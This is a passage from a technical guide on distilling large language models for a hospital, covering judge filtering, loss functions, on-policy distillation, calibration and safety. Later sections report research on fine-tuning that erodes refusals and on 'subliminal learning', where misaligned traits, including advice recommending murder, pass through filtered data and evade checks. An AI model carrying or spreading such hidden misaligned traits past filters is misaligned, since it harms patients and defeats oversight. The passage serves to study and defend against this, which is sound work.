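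Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts are hard, and the teacher makes a dangerous error in 60% of its drafts for them. The first attempt produces 600 dangerous drafts for these prompts and 200 for the other 9,000, or 800 in all. Each new draft for a hard prompt has a 38% chance of being acceptable and passing (0.40 × 0.95) and a 15% chance of being dangerous and passing (0.60 × 0.25). Therefore, 28% of the accepted drafts for hard prompts are dangerous (0.15 / (0.38 + 0.15)).

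Resampling doesn't change that share, but it keeps more of the hard prompts. With one draft each, 470 of the 1,000 drop out, but none do if attempts are unlimited.

| Method | Other prompts kept | Hard prompts kept | Dangerous drafts kept | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft per prompt | 8,410 | 530 | 200 | 2.2% |
| Resample until a draft passes | 9,000 | 1,000 | 337 | 3.4% |

The hospital would pay for about 1,500 extra drafts and get a more dangerous training set. If the judge caught only 30% of the dangerous drafts for hard prompts, the same share as for the rare condition, more than half of the drafts it accepted for those prompts would be dangerous.

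The hospital would do better to treat repeated failure as a warning. If clinicians took over every prompt whose first two drafts failed, they would receive about 260 prompts, of which about 220 would be hard. But about 220 of the drafts accepted for the roughly 780 hard prompts that passed within two attempts would still be dangerous, so the hospital would also need to inspect a sample of accepted drafts.

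### Rewriting a draft

A judge can correct a draft instead of rejecting it. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) gives an example in which the teacher is asked for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides 3 and 2, but multiplies the sides and answers 6. The developer can keep this solution, discard it, replace it with a fresh explanation of the correct answer, 10, or keep the mistaken reasoning and append a correction. The last option shows the student how to recover from an error. For discharge advice, the reasoning would need to be clearly separated from the final text, because a patient should never read a wrong dose followed by the right one.

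To build a car-sales chatbot, Dashore and colleagues used a judge much larger than the teacher to rewrite every teacher output. They fine-tuned the student on the rewrites, then trained it on pairs in which the rewrite was the preferred answer and the teacher's original was the rejected one. The student, with 10 billion parameters, completed all 120 test scenarios and beat its 70-billion-parameter teacher overall and on two of the chatbot's component tasks. However, car sales is not a safety-critical use, and the experiment did not separate the effect of rewriting from that of the rest of the training.

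Rewriting can repair an unclear sentence or add a missing warning, and it saves prompts that a filter would discard. But the judge can also change a correct dose into a wrong one. Training on pairs of originals and rewrites makes this worse, because it pushes the student towards the judge's error and away from the teacher's correct text. If a hospital uses rewriting, software should compare the doses, drug names and dates in the two versions and send any difference to a pharmacist. A different model should then check the rewrite.

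Targeted repairs may work better than simple retries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared generating up to five new answers with a procedure that tried to identify what was wrong and could then make token sampling less random, tell the model to use only the source passage, or write a new question. A separate step rewrote low-quality answers. On samples from the largest of their three models, the pipeline with repairs caught 89.3% of the planted defects, against 48.7% with simple retries. Part of this difference may come from how caught defects were counted, since retrying a spoiled sample can produce a good answer.

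### Removing duplicates and reserving places for rare cases

A large collection will contain many nearly identical drafts about common operations. Without a limit, the student trains on these far more often than on anything else. Software can easily remove exact copies and can find close matches by comparing wording, but it will miss drafts that give the same advice in different words.

Removing closely matching drafts is risky in medicine because two drafts may be identical except that one says "5 mg" and the other "50 mg", and the software might keep the wrong one. If two drafts differ in a number, a drug name or a word such as "not", the software should not automatically remove either.

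The benefit of removing duplicates is also uncertain. Guha and colleagues tested three levels of strictness with one, four and 16 answers per question and found no clear trend. On their science questions, all nine combinations had average scores between 34.2 and 36.2. These scores came from general benchmarks, which would not show whether a student had seen too few cases of a rare condition.

The hospital can reserve a fixed number of places for each rare condition so that none disappears from the collection, but this doesn't improve the drafts. If the hospital filled 1,000 places with judge-approved drafts on the rare condition, about 240 would be dangerous. It makes more sense for clinicians to read all 175 accepted drafts, which would take about 15 hours at five minutes each. They should also read the 25 rejected drafts, because seven of those are acceptable and the collection has few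 acceptable drafts on the condition.

Difficulty alone is a poor guide to which cases belong in the training set. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges, found more ambiguous or wrong labels among the items that were hardest for judges. A small model trained to judge such conversations scored less than half as high when trained on the hardest fifth as when trained on the easiest three-fifths. Only cases that are hard because they are rare should go straight into the training set, since others are hard because the record is contradictory or the label is wrong.

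### Whether filtering improves the student

Removing the teacher's wrong answers did not help in several experiments. When Panigrahi and colleagues added a correctness filter to the grade-school mathematics experiment they had used to test GRACE, the students did worse.

The way they refilled the training set probably explains part of this. They collected 16 solutions per problem, removed the wrong ones and sampled from the rest, with repetition, until they had 16 again. If only four of the 16 were correct, the filtered set would contain about four copies of each instead of 16 different solutions. The filtered and unfiltered sets therefore differed in variety as well as correctness.

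Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and then drew 31,600 from what remained, so that every training set was the same size. Students trained on a random half of the mathematics answers averaged 64.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 61.4 for students trained on answers that a GPT model had verified. In mathematics, code and science, no filter clearly beat keeping everything, so they left out the filtering step. With an earlier dataset, verification lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5.

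Yu and colleagues divided one teacher's attempts at 3,000 mathematics problems into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions, and trained separate students on each set. On mathematics tests, the students trained only on incorrect solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. Adding incorrect solutions helped most when correct ones were scarce. With 512 correct solutions, adding five times as many incorrect ones raised a small student's average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%.

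Yu and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns how to organise a long chain of reasoning. A solution with one arithmetic slip can still show how to divide a problem into parts and check the result. Their set of incorrect solutions must also have contained more attempts at hard problems, which may have offset some of the harm from the errors.

Discarding wrong answers can leave fewer different examples of a method the student needs to learn, and it can remove whole problems that the teacher rarely solves. Both losses are greatest when the teacher is weak and the dataset is small. They matter less if the teacher can supply enough varied, correct answers to the same problems.

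Other experiments favour filtering. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), students trained on the answers that a judge rated highest generally did better than students trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers, though the amount of data seemed to matter more as the sets grew. In the rare-disease study, deleting the telltale phrases produced a small gain. That filter removed a specific, known fault and kept every case, so it avoided both kinds of loss.

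Most of this evidence has little to do with dangerous errors. Benchmarks count correct final answers, and a student can reach the right number despite a faulty step in its training data. But a student trained on discharge advice learns the doses in the text, including any wrong ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that filtering changed their students' scores by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score measured shared wording with a reference answer, so one wrong dose in a page of advice would barely affect it.

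The hospital therefore still has good reason to remove drafts with known dangerous errors, but it should replace them with corrected drafts for the same patients where it can. Removing drafts just because a judge scores them low for style or general quality is harder to justify. The hospital can test its filter by training three students: one on all the drafts, one on the filtered drafts, and one on a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. Comparing the last two shows whether filtering works better than random selection, and comparing the first and third shows the effect of training on less data. Clinicians should count each student's dangerous errors on the gold set, with separate totals for rare conditions.

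## Training the student on the selected outputs

The hospital can now train its small model, the student, on the filtered drafts. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, and the developer chooses how to calculate it. That choice affects how the student behaves after it makes a mistake and whether its confidence scores are reliable.

### Learning from text and from probabilities

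If the teacher provides only text, the usual loss is cross-entropy. For a prompt $x$ and a draft with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, it is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the probability the student assigns to the draft's next token, given the prompt and the draft so far. If the draft says "Take this tablet with food" and the student assigns "food" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11.

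A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them instead. A model first computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. Hinton and colleagues divided the scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

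The student's probabilities $q_i^{(T)}$ come from the same calculation on its own scores. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens have more influence on training. The factor $T^2$ keeps the size of the updates roughly constant when $T$ changes. If the teacher gives "food" 0.60, "water" 0.39 and "alcohol" 0.01, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 0.52, 0.42 and 0.07. A student that matched the new probabilities perfectly would still give "alcohol" 0.01 when used at a temperature of 1.

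Many developers add the two losses together. *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Witossek, 2025), a thesis at the German Aerospace Center, did this for a model that turns passengers' requests into commands for an autonomous vehicle. The teacher had 8 billion parameters and the students had 1 billion. A student trained only on the correct outputs accepted 39.6% of the unsafe or unknown requests that it should have rejected. A student that also learned from the teacher's probabilities accepted 15.1%, and the teacher accepted 2.8%. The second student also rejected slightly fewer valid commands than the first (7.5% against 8.9%), so it was not simply more cautious. The test requests were synthetic, and Witossek considers a 15.1% failure rate far too high for a real vehicle.

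### How the loss treats an unlikely word

At a temperature of 1, $L_{\text{soft}}$ is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$. Swapping the two gives the reverse divergence:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Both are zero when the models agree exactly. The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability, and the reverse version by the student's. The difference matters for two imperfect students that are completing "Take this tablet with":

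| | "food" | "water" | "alcohol" | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Student B | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Student B scores better on the forward divergence, although it would recommend alcohol three times in ten. The term for "alcohol" is tiny (-0.03) because the teacher almost never uses the word, so student B's loss comes only from the probability missing from "food" and "water". In the reverse divergence, "alcohol" adds 1.02 (0.30 × log 30) to student B's loss, so student A scores better despite rarely mentioning water.

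Ordinary fine-tuning behaves like minimizing the forward divergence. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that cross-entropy on text sampled from the teacher estimates this divergence, apart from a term that the student cannot change.

Reverse divergence looks safer here, but *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that it penalises a student only for giving probability to options the teacher avoids, not for dropping options the teacher uses. Suppose the teacher adds a certain warning in 5% of cases because few patients need it. A student that never adds the warning has a reverse divergence of only 0.05, but its forward divergence is infinite. A hospital that trains with reverse divergence should therefore check specifically for missing rare warnings.

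### Drift after a first mistake

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output. For example, it might write "40 mg" for a patient whose record says 4 mg. If no draft in the training set contains such an error, the student hasn't been trained to continue from one. It may calculate a daily total from the wrong dose, then describe side effects to match. Each step takes the text further from the training data, so the problem grows as the text gets longer.

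On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own writing. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher reads the answer and computes how probable it would have found each token. The loss is the reverse divergence, averaged over the student's text:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

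The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}$ means an average over answers the student writes. In practice, each token gets the score $\log p - \log q$. When student B writes "alcohol", the score is log(0.01 / 0.30), or -3.4, and training makes the word less likely. When it writes "food", the score is +0.36. Reinforcement learning, as in MedPsy's last stages, typically gives one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show where any mistake was.

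The teacher scores single tokens, so its scores don't measure how dangerous a text is overall. In Lu's example, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. In the hospital's case, the teacher would give "40" a very bad score but might give a good one to the daily total calculated from it.

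On-policy training also bypasses much of the filtering described in the previous section. The filter checks the teacher's drafts, but in this stage the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's own unfiltered text. If the teacher assigns a high probability to a wrong maximum dose, training will reward the student for writing it. The method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models as teachers.

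### Accuracy, cost and collapse

Lu, at Thinking Machines Lab, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. The student then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70%.

Lu estimates that reaching the same score with further fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure applies if the teacher's answers already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them. Lu did not run the longer fine-tuning, so both figures depend on extending a trend line.

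The Qwen3 developers, whose result Lu set out to replicate, had tried both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation on a student that scored 55.0% on the same test. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

Lu's experiment provides less evidence about shrinking a model than it first appears to, because the teacher that produced the 70% had 8 billion parameters, the same as the student. Lu used this teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one, but still calculated the compute for the larger teacher.

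Later work shows that the method can also fail badly. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested several pairs of models on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The table shows one success and one failure.

| | 1.5B teacher, 1.5B student | 4B teacher, 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 39.3% | 19.6% |
| Student's accuracy before | 20.9% | 0.2% |
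| Student's accuracy after | 37.1% | 5.4% |
| Answers cut off at the length limit, after | 16.5% | 99.4% |
| Severely repetitive answers, after | 0% | 38.0% |

The teacher in the second column almost never repeated itself, but it gave high scores to repetitive text when the student wrote it, probably because repetition is easy to predict. The student then produced more of it. This kind of reward is "unhackable" in Lu's sense, that a low divergence always means the teacher assigns the text a high probability, but Cui and colleagues show that a teacher can assign a high probability to very poor text. The loss fell as smoothly in the failed run as in the successful one, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the failure.

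Leaving out answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the student on text before the on-policy stage also reduced the collapse. Lu's student had already been fine-tuned this way.

Even in the successful runs, on-policy distillation made correct answers more frequent but did not teach the student to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues let the original student try some problems up to 1,024 times and checked doubtful solutions by hand. It solved 73 problems at least once, including every problem that the trained students could solve. Both successful teachers were made by further training the same model used as the student, so they may have had little new knowledge to pass on. Still, a hospital should not rely on this stage to teach doses that the student has never seen. Fine-tuning on text, or including a drug list in the prompt, is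 better suited to that.

A related method, on-policy self-distillation, uses one model as both teacher and student but shows the correct solution only to the teacher. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that it made five reasoning models worse on long chains of reasoning. The teacher's guidance depends on information that the student won't have, as do the solutions in the previous section that were written with the answer in view.

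### A motion planner for cars

Drift is a particular concern in driving, where one bad position affects all the later ones. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues, 2026) distills an 8-billion-parameter planner into one with 1.7 billion. Both planners take a text description of nearby objects and the car's recent movement, then output a short explanation and six positions for the car over the next three seconds.

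The student learned partly from its own plans. At each token, it matched the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, using a divergence halfway between forward and reverse:

$$D_{\text{mixed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

A second student of the same size was a reinforcement-learning baseline. The researchers compared the plans with recordings of real drives in 5,119 scenes. A collision means the car's outline at a planned position would overlap another object.

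| Model | Average distance from the recorded path | Average collision rate | Collision rate at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8B | 0.355 m | 0.101% | 0.254% |
| Distilled student, 1.7B | 0.373 m | 0.138% | 0.345% |
| Reinforcement-learning student, 1.7B | 0.579 m | 0.363% | 0.765% |

The distilled student's average distance was only 5% worse than the teacher's, but its collision rate was 37% higher. At three seconds, the rates correspond to about 18 scenes for the student and 13 for the teacher, so few that the difference could be chance. That uncertainty is itself a problem for a safety case. In one difficult scene, both students missed a turn that the teacher made.

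The baseline's reward was $\log p - \log q$ for the token it had chosen, which is the score that Lu calls on-policy distillation. It received no reward for avoiding collisions or arriving safely. The comparison is therefore mainly between learning from the teacher's whole set of probabilities and learning from one token at a time. From the whole set, the student can learn that "3" and "4" are both reasonable next digits and "9" is not. Using the whole set takes much more memory when the vocabulary is large, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a compromise that uses only the top 16 tokens.

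The two students also trained on different data. Half of the distilled student's training sequences were correct answers from the dataset, while the baseline learned only from its own outputs. Those correct answers may explain some of the gap.

Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a student on the teacher's text alone, so the study can't show whether on-policy training reduced drift. They also chose the best version of each model using the same 5,119 scenes on which they report results, which tends to inflate those results. Most importantly, they ran no closed-loop tests, in which the car carries out each plan and the next plan starts from where the car ends up. In their test, every plan starts from the recorded position of a human-driven car, so a small error can't lead the car into an unfamiliar situation. They leave closed-loop simulation to future work, and a vehicle maker would need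 it before any road trial.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Most small models have learned to refuse dangerous requests before a hospital or vehicle maker fine-tunes them. Fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce this behaviour. If every example in the new data shows the model doing what the user asks, the loss does not reward it for continuing to refuse. A filter for harmful text will not flag these examples, because they contain none.

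Training on safe refusals can have the same effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three students safer. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages and fine-tuned the students on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other requests in ten languages, including four from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test requests.

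| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise for Llama was not statistically significant, but the other two rises were, and they persisted when the researchers repeated the training. Qwen's rate rose most, from 8.0% to 14.1%, in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three languages with the least text available for training. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

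The researchers suggest three causes. First, about a third of o1-mini's answers carefully discussed a sensitive subject instead of simply refusing, and a small model may learn to discuss the subject without learning to be careful. Second, students may exaggerate the teacher's few failures. Third, narrow training may erase older abilities.

The last column of the table supports the first explanation. When the researchers removed the careful discussions and trained only on simple refusals, two students became safer than they were before training. Gemma was still less safe than before, and all three students remained worse at grade-school mathematics. Llama's mathematics score fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on the full dataset and to 61.5% after training on the restricted one. The restricted dataset was also smaller, and the paper does not separate the effects of size and content.

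In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three students on about 11,000 ordinary instructions that included no harmful requests. The training loss weighted cross-entropy and forward divergence equally. Some training runs used a chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and others used plain text. All the tests used the chat template, as a deployed model would.

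Before training, the Gemma student complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Afterwards, it complied with 51.4% if training had used the chat template and 19.2% if it had used plain text. On another benchmark, the Qwen student's compliance rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the template but was almost unchanged without it, at 17.8%. The Llama student's compliance rose sharply either way, from 12.2% to 39.8% with the template and 29.8% without it. The template made a similar difference when the researchers trained with reverse divergence, so changing the loss does not avoid the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning with the template raised the Gemma student's compliance to a similar level, 53.2%, which suggests that distillation itself was not the main cause.

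Budathoki and colleagues also compared the models' average internal activity for harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference as a direction that represents refusal. In the Gemma student, training with the template more than halved the separation between the two kinds of request along this direction, while plain-text training barely changed it. They think training on compliant answers between the chat markers overwrites a link between those markers and refusing.

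They suggest training on plain text and deploying with the chat template, but this loses much of the benefit of training. On ordinary instructions, training with the template raised Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers from 22.4 to 30.2, while training without it raised the score only to 23.6. Plain-text training may appear protective partly because less of what the student learns carries over to the chat format. An equal mix of the two formats kept most of the gain (29.6), but the student still complied with 38.9% of harmful requests.

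Lu's work suggests another possible repair, which is on-policy distillation on general prompts with the original model as the teacher. Fine-tuning a model on company documents and chat data had lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. Lu did not test refusals, so a hospital would have to measure whether they recover too.

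The hospital should run the same refusal test before and after training, in every language its patients use. The test should include requests from its own setting, such as a patient asking to double a dose, as well as legitimate requests that the student must not refuse. Witossek's result suggests adding training examples in which the right answer is to decline.

### What the student's confidence is worth

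Many deployments use the student's confidence to decide when to call a human. A hospital might send a draft straight to the patient if the confidence is above 0.9, and to a clinician otherwise. The confidence may be the probability the student computes for its answer, or a number it writes, such as "Confidence: 0.95". Either is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct.

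The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$. Suppose 800 of 1,000 drafts have an average confidence of 0.95 but only 85% of those 800 are correct, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 55% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. This seemingly small error matters if the 800 go out without review, because patients then receive 120 faulty drafts instead of the 40 expected from the confidence scores.

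Training on text alone encourages this kind of error. The training target gives each word in a draft a probability of 100%, so a student that sees the same drafts several times can become nearly certain of each word. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that models from several families became overconfident after this kind of fine-tuning. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to every other token, reduced the error in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but helped much less at 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, the sizes a hospital is most likely to distill.

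Matching the teacher's probabilities helps only if the teacher is well calibrated. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher averaged 74.5% confidence on algebra questions but answered only 44.7% correctly. Its student averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A second student, trained on probabilities that a small added network read from the teacher's internal activity, averaged 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy.

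On-policy training does not cure overconfidence either. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation with a teacher that could see the solution. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on science questions rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.97. The teacher was confident because it could see the solution, but the student learned that confidence without having the solution. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 to 48 percentage points, so training had not created the overconfidence, but the trained model was still nearly certain on average while getting about half the questions wrong.

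Their remedy is to have the student attempt each training question several times, and to replace its stated confidence with the share of attempts that were correct. This lowered the student's average confidence to 0.38 while its accuracy stayed about the same, so it was now underconfident. Underconfidence is the safer error when deciding when to call a clinician, although it creates more work. The method needs a reliable way to check answers, and free-text advice lacks one.

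Fine-tuning on text can leave a model well calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.034 for a 4-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning. The model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 88% of the time. However, its training data included exercises in assessing its own answers, and the tests covered the same seven tasks as the training. A student trained only on finished discharge advice would get no practice at assessing its own answers.

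The hospital should therefore use the raw score only to rank drafts, and only after checking that dangerous drafts tend to score lower. It can run the finished, compressed student on labelled cases held out of training, and count the dangerous errors above each possible threshold for skipping review. If 700 drafts score above a threshold and seven of them are dangerous, about 1 in 100 drafts that skip review will be dangerous. Rare conditions need their own count, because the student's scores for them may be just as high even though it trained on far fewer examples. If no threshold gives an acceptable rate, clinicians will have to read every draft.

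## Hidden traits that pass through filtered data

The checks described so far look for errors in a draft, such as an unsafe dose or a missing warning. But a student can also pick up a teacher's habits from error-free text unrelated to those habits, an effect known as subliminal learning. If a teacher tended to play down symptoms, the hospital's student might learn to do the same, even from drafts that clinicians had read and approved.

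### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). They published the full paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the teacher. They gave it a system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's first message, saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. Software discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and simple punctuation, and the researchers fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the owl prompt.

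The model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The other nine animals and trees in the main experiment gave similar results. Numbers from a teacher with no such prompt, or from teachers prompted to favour something else, caused no comparable shift, so training on numbers in general can't explain it. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, which suggests that much of the signal is in their order.

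The second trait, misalignment, was more serious. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which earlier research had found makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. This teacher also wrote number lists, and the filter removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers then asked the student eight neutral questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. Almost 10% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers, and students of two well-behaved teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

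A third experiment was closer to an ordinary distillation pipeline. The misaligned teacher wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept a solution only if its answer was correct and a judge found no sign of misalignment. This filter removed 56% of the solutions. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder, while the control students did so less than 1% of the time. The hospital's filter also combines an answer check with a judge.

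Cloud and colleagues read the most common outputs for hints of the trait that the filters might have missed and found none. A model used to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. When they put the examples in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences did not reliably change. The signal therefore seems to work through training rather than through anything a reader could find in the text.

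### Why numbers can change an animal preference

Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its liking for owls equals *a*, and its tendency to write the digit 8 equals *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* by 0.10, so the teacher also writes 8 more often. A student with the same starting parameters trains only on the teacher's numbers, so its *a* + *b* also rises by 0.10, with training raising each parameter equally, by 0.05. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by 0.05, although none of its training data was about owls.

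In a different student model, the tendency to write 8 might depend on *b* and a third parameter, so that student could learn the same numbers without changing *a*.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the shared starting parameters in the direction $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one training step to match the teacher's outputs $f_i(x)$ on some inputs $x$. If the loss is the squared difference between their outputs, the student's change $\Delta_S$ satisfies

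$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i \bigl(\nabla f_i(x)\cdot \Delta_T\bigr)^2\right] \ge 0$$

The term in round brackets measures how strongly the teacher's change affected output $i$ on input $x$. Its square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Unless the teacher's change had no effect on any of these outputs, the student moves towards the teacher and gets slightly better at whatever the teacher was learning, such as naming owls. The proof also covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

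The theorem covers a single small training step on the teacher's complete outputs, whereas real students train for many steps on sampled and filtered text. It also guarantees only the direction of the change, so the change could be too small to notice. The guarantee does not hold if the teacher and student start from different parameters. In that case, to a first approximation, the student learns what it would have learned from the teacher before the teacher acquired the trait.

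The language-model experiments fit this. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass a preference to Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and GPT-4.1 did not reliably pass one to its smaller versions. Among different models, preferences passed reliably only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting parameters.

This lowers the risk for most distillation projects, because a small student can't start with the same parameters as a much larger teacher. But in experiments with small image classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that a student with different starting parameters acquired part of the trait if it had first learned to imitate the teacher's initial state. Companies often train their small models to imitate their large ones, so two models from one family may be more alike than their sizes suggest.

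### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher and lower ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. They note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results could have the same cause.

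*A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) did find a little transfer after training all the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model. One student learned from a teacher that loved ravens and another from a teacher that loved snails. The first student's odds of preferring ravens to snails were only about 2 to 4% higher than the second's. The training run was also much shorter than the owl experiment's. LoRA therefore doesn't seem necessary for the effect, but it may largely determine whether the effect is big enough to matter. A hospital would probably use LoRA because it needs less computing power.

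Nief and colleagues also found that the student usually shows the trait only when its prompt resembles the one used in training. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 97.9% of the time with that prompt but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's default prompt, which was less than the untrained model's 8.9%.

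They take this as evidence that the effect is fragile, which is true when the prompt changes. But a hospital would normally keep the same system prompt from training to deployment, so the effect could still reach its patients. An outside auditor who tested the student under a different prompt might not detect it.

### Larger datasets and software agents

A student trained on more teacher-generated data can pick up the teacher's hidden trait more precisely. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on 1,000 to 40,000 number lists. With little data, a student often picked up something close to the trait, such as a liking for lions from a teacher that loved tigers. The teacher's animal gained more than every alternative for only two of 16 animals at 1,000 examples, but for 14 at 40,000. When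 they kept the total amount of training constant, the effect still grew with the number of different examples, so repetition doesn't explain it.

They also gave a teacher a system prompt that told it to be evil and had it write only numbers. Judges rated 2.0% of a control student's answers to 300 questions as unsafe. For students trained on the evil teacher's numbers, the figure was 10.7% with 10,000 examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. Human raters gave slightly higher figures. Yet the probability that the student would start by refusing a harmful request barely changed, so the refusal test recommended in the previous section could have missed the problem. Because the unsafe rate rose with the number of examples, a pilot with 1,000 drafts could also miss a problem that would appear with the full dataset.

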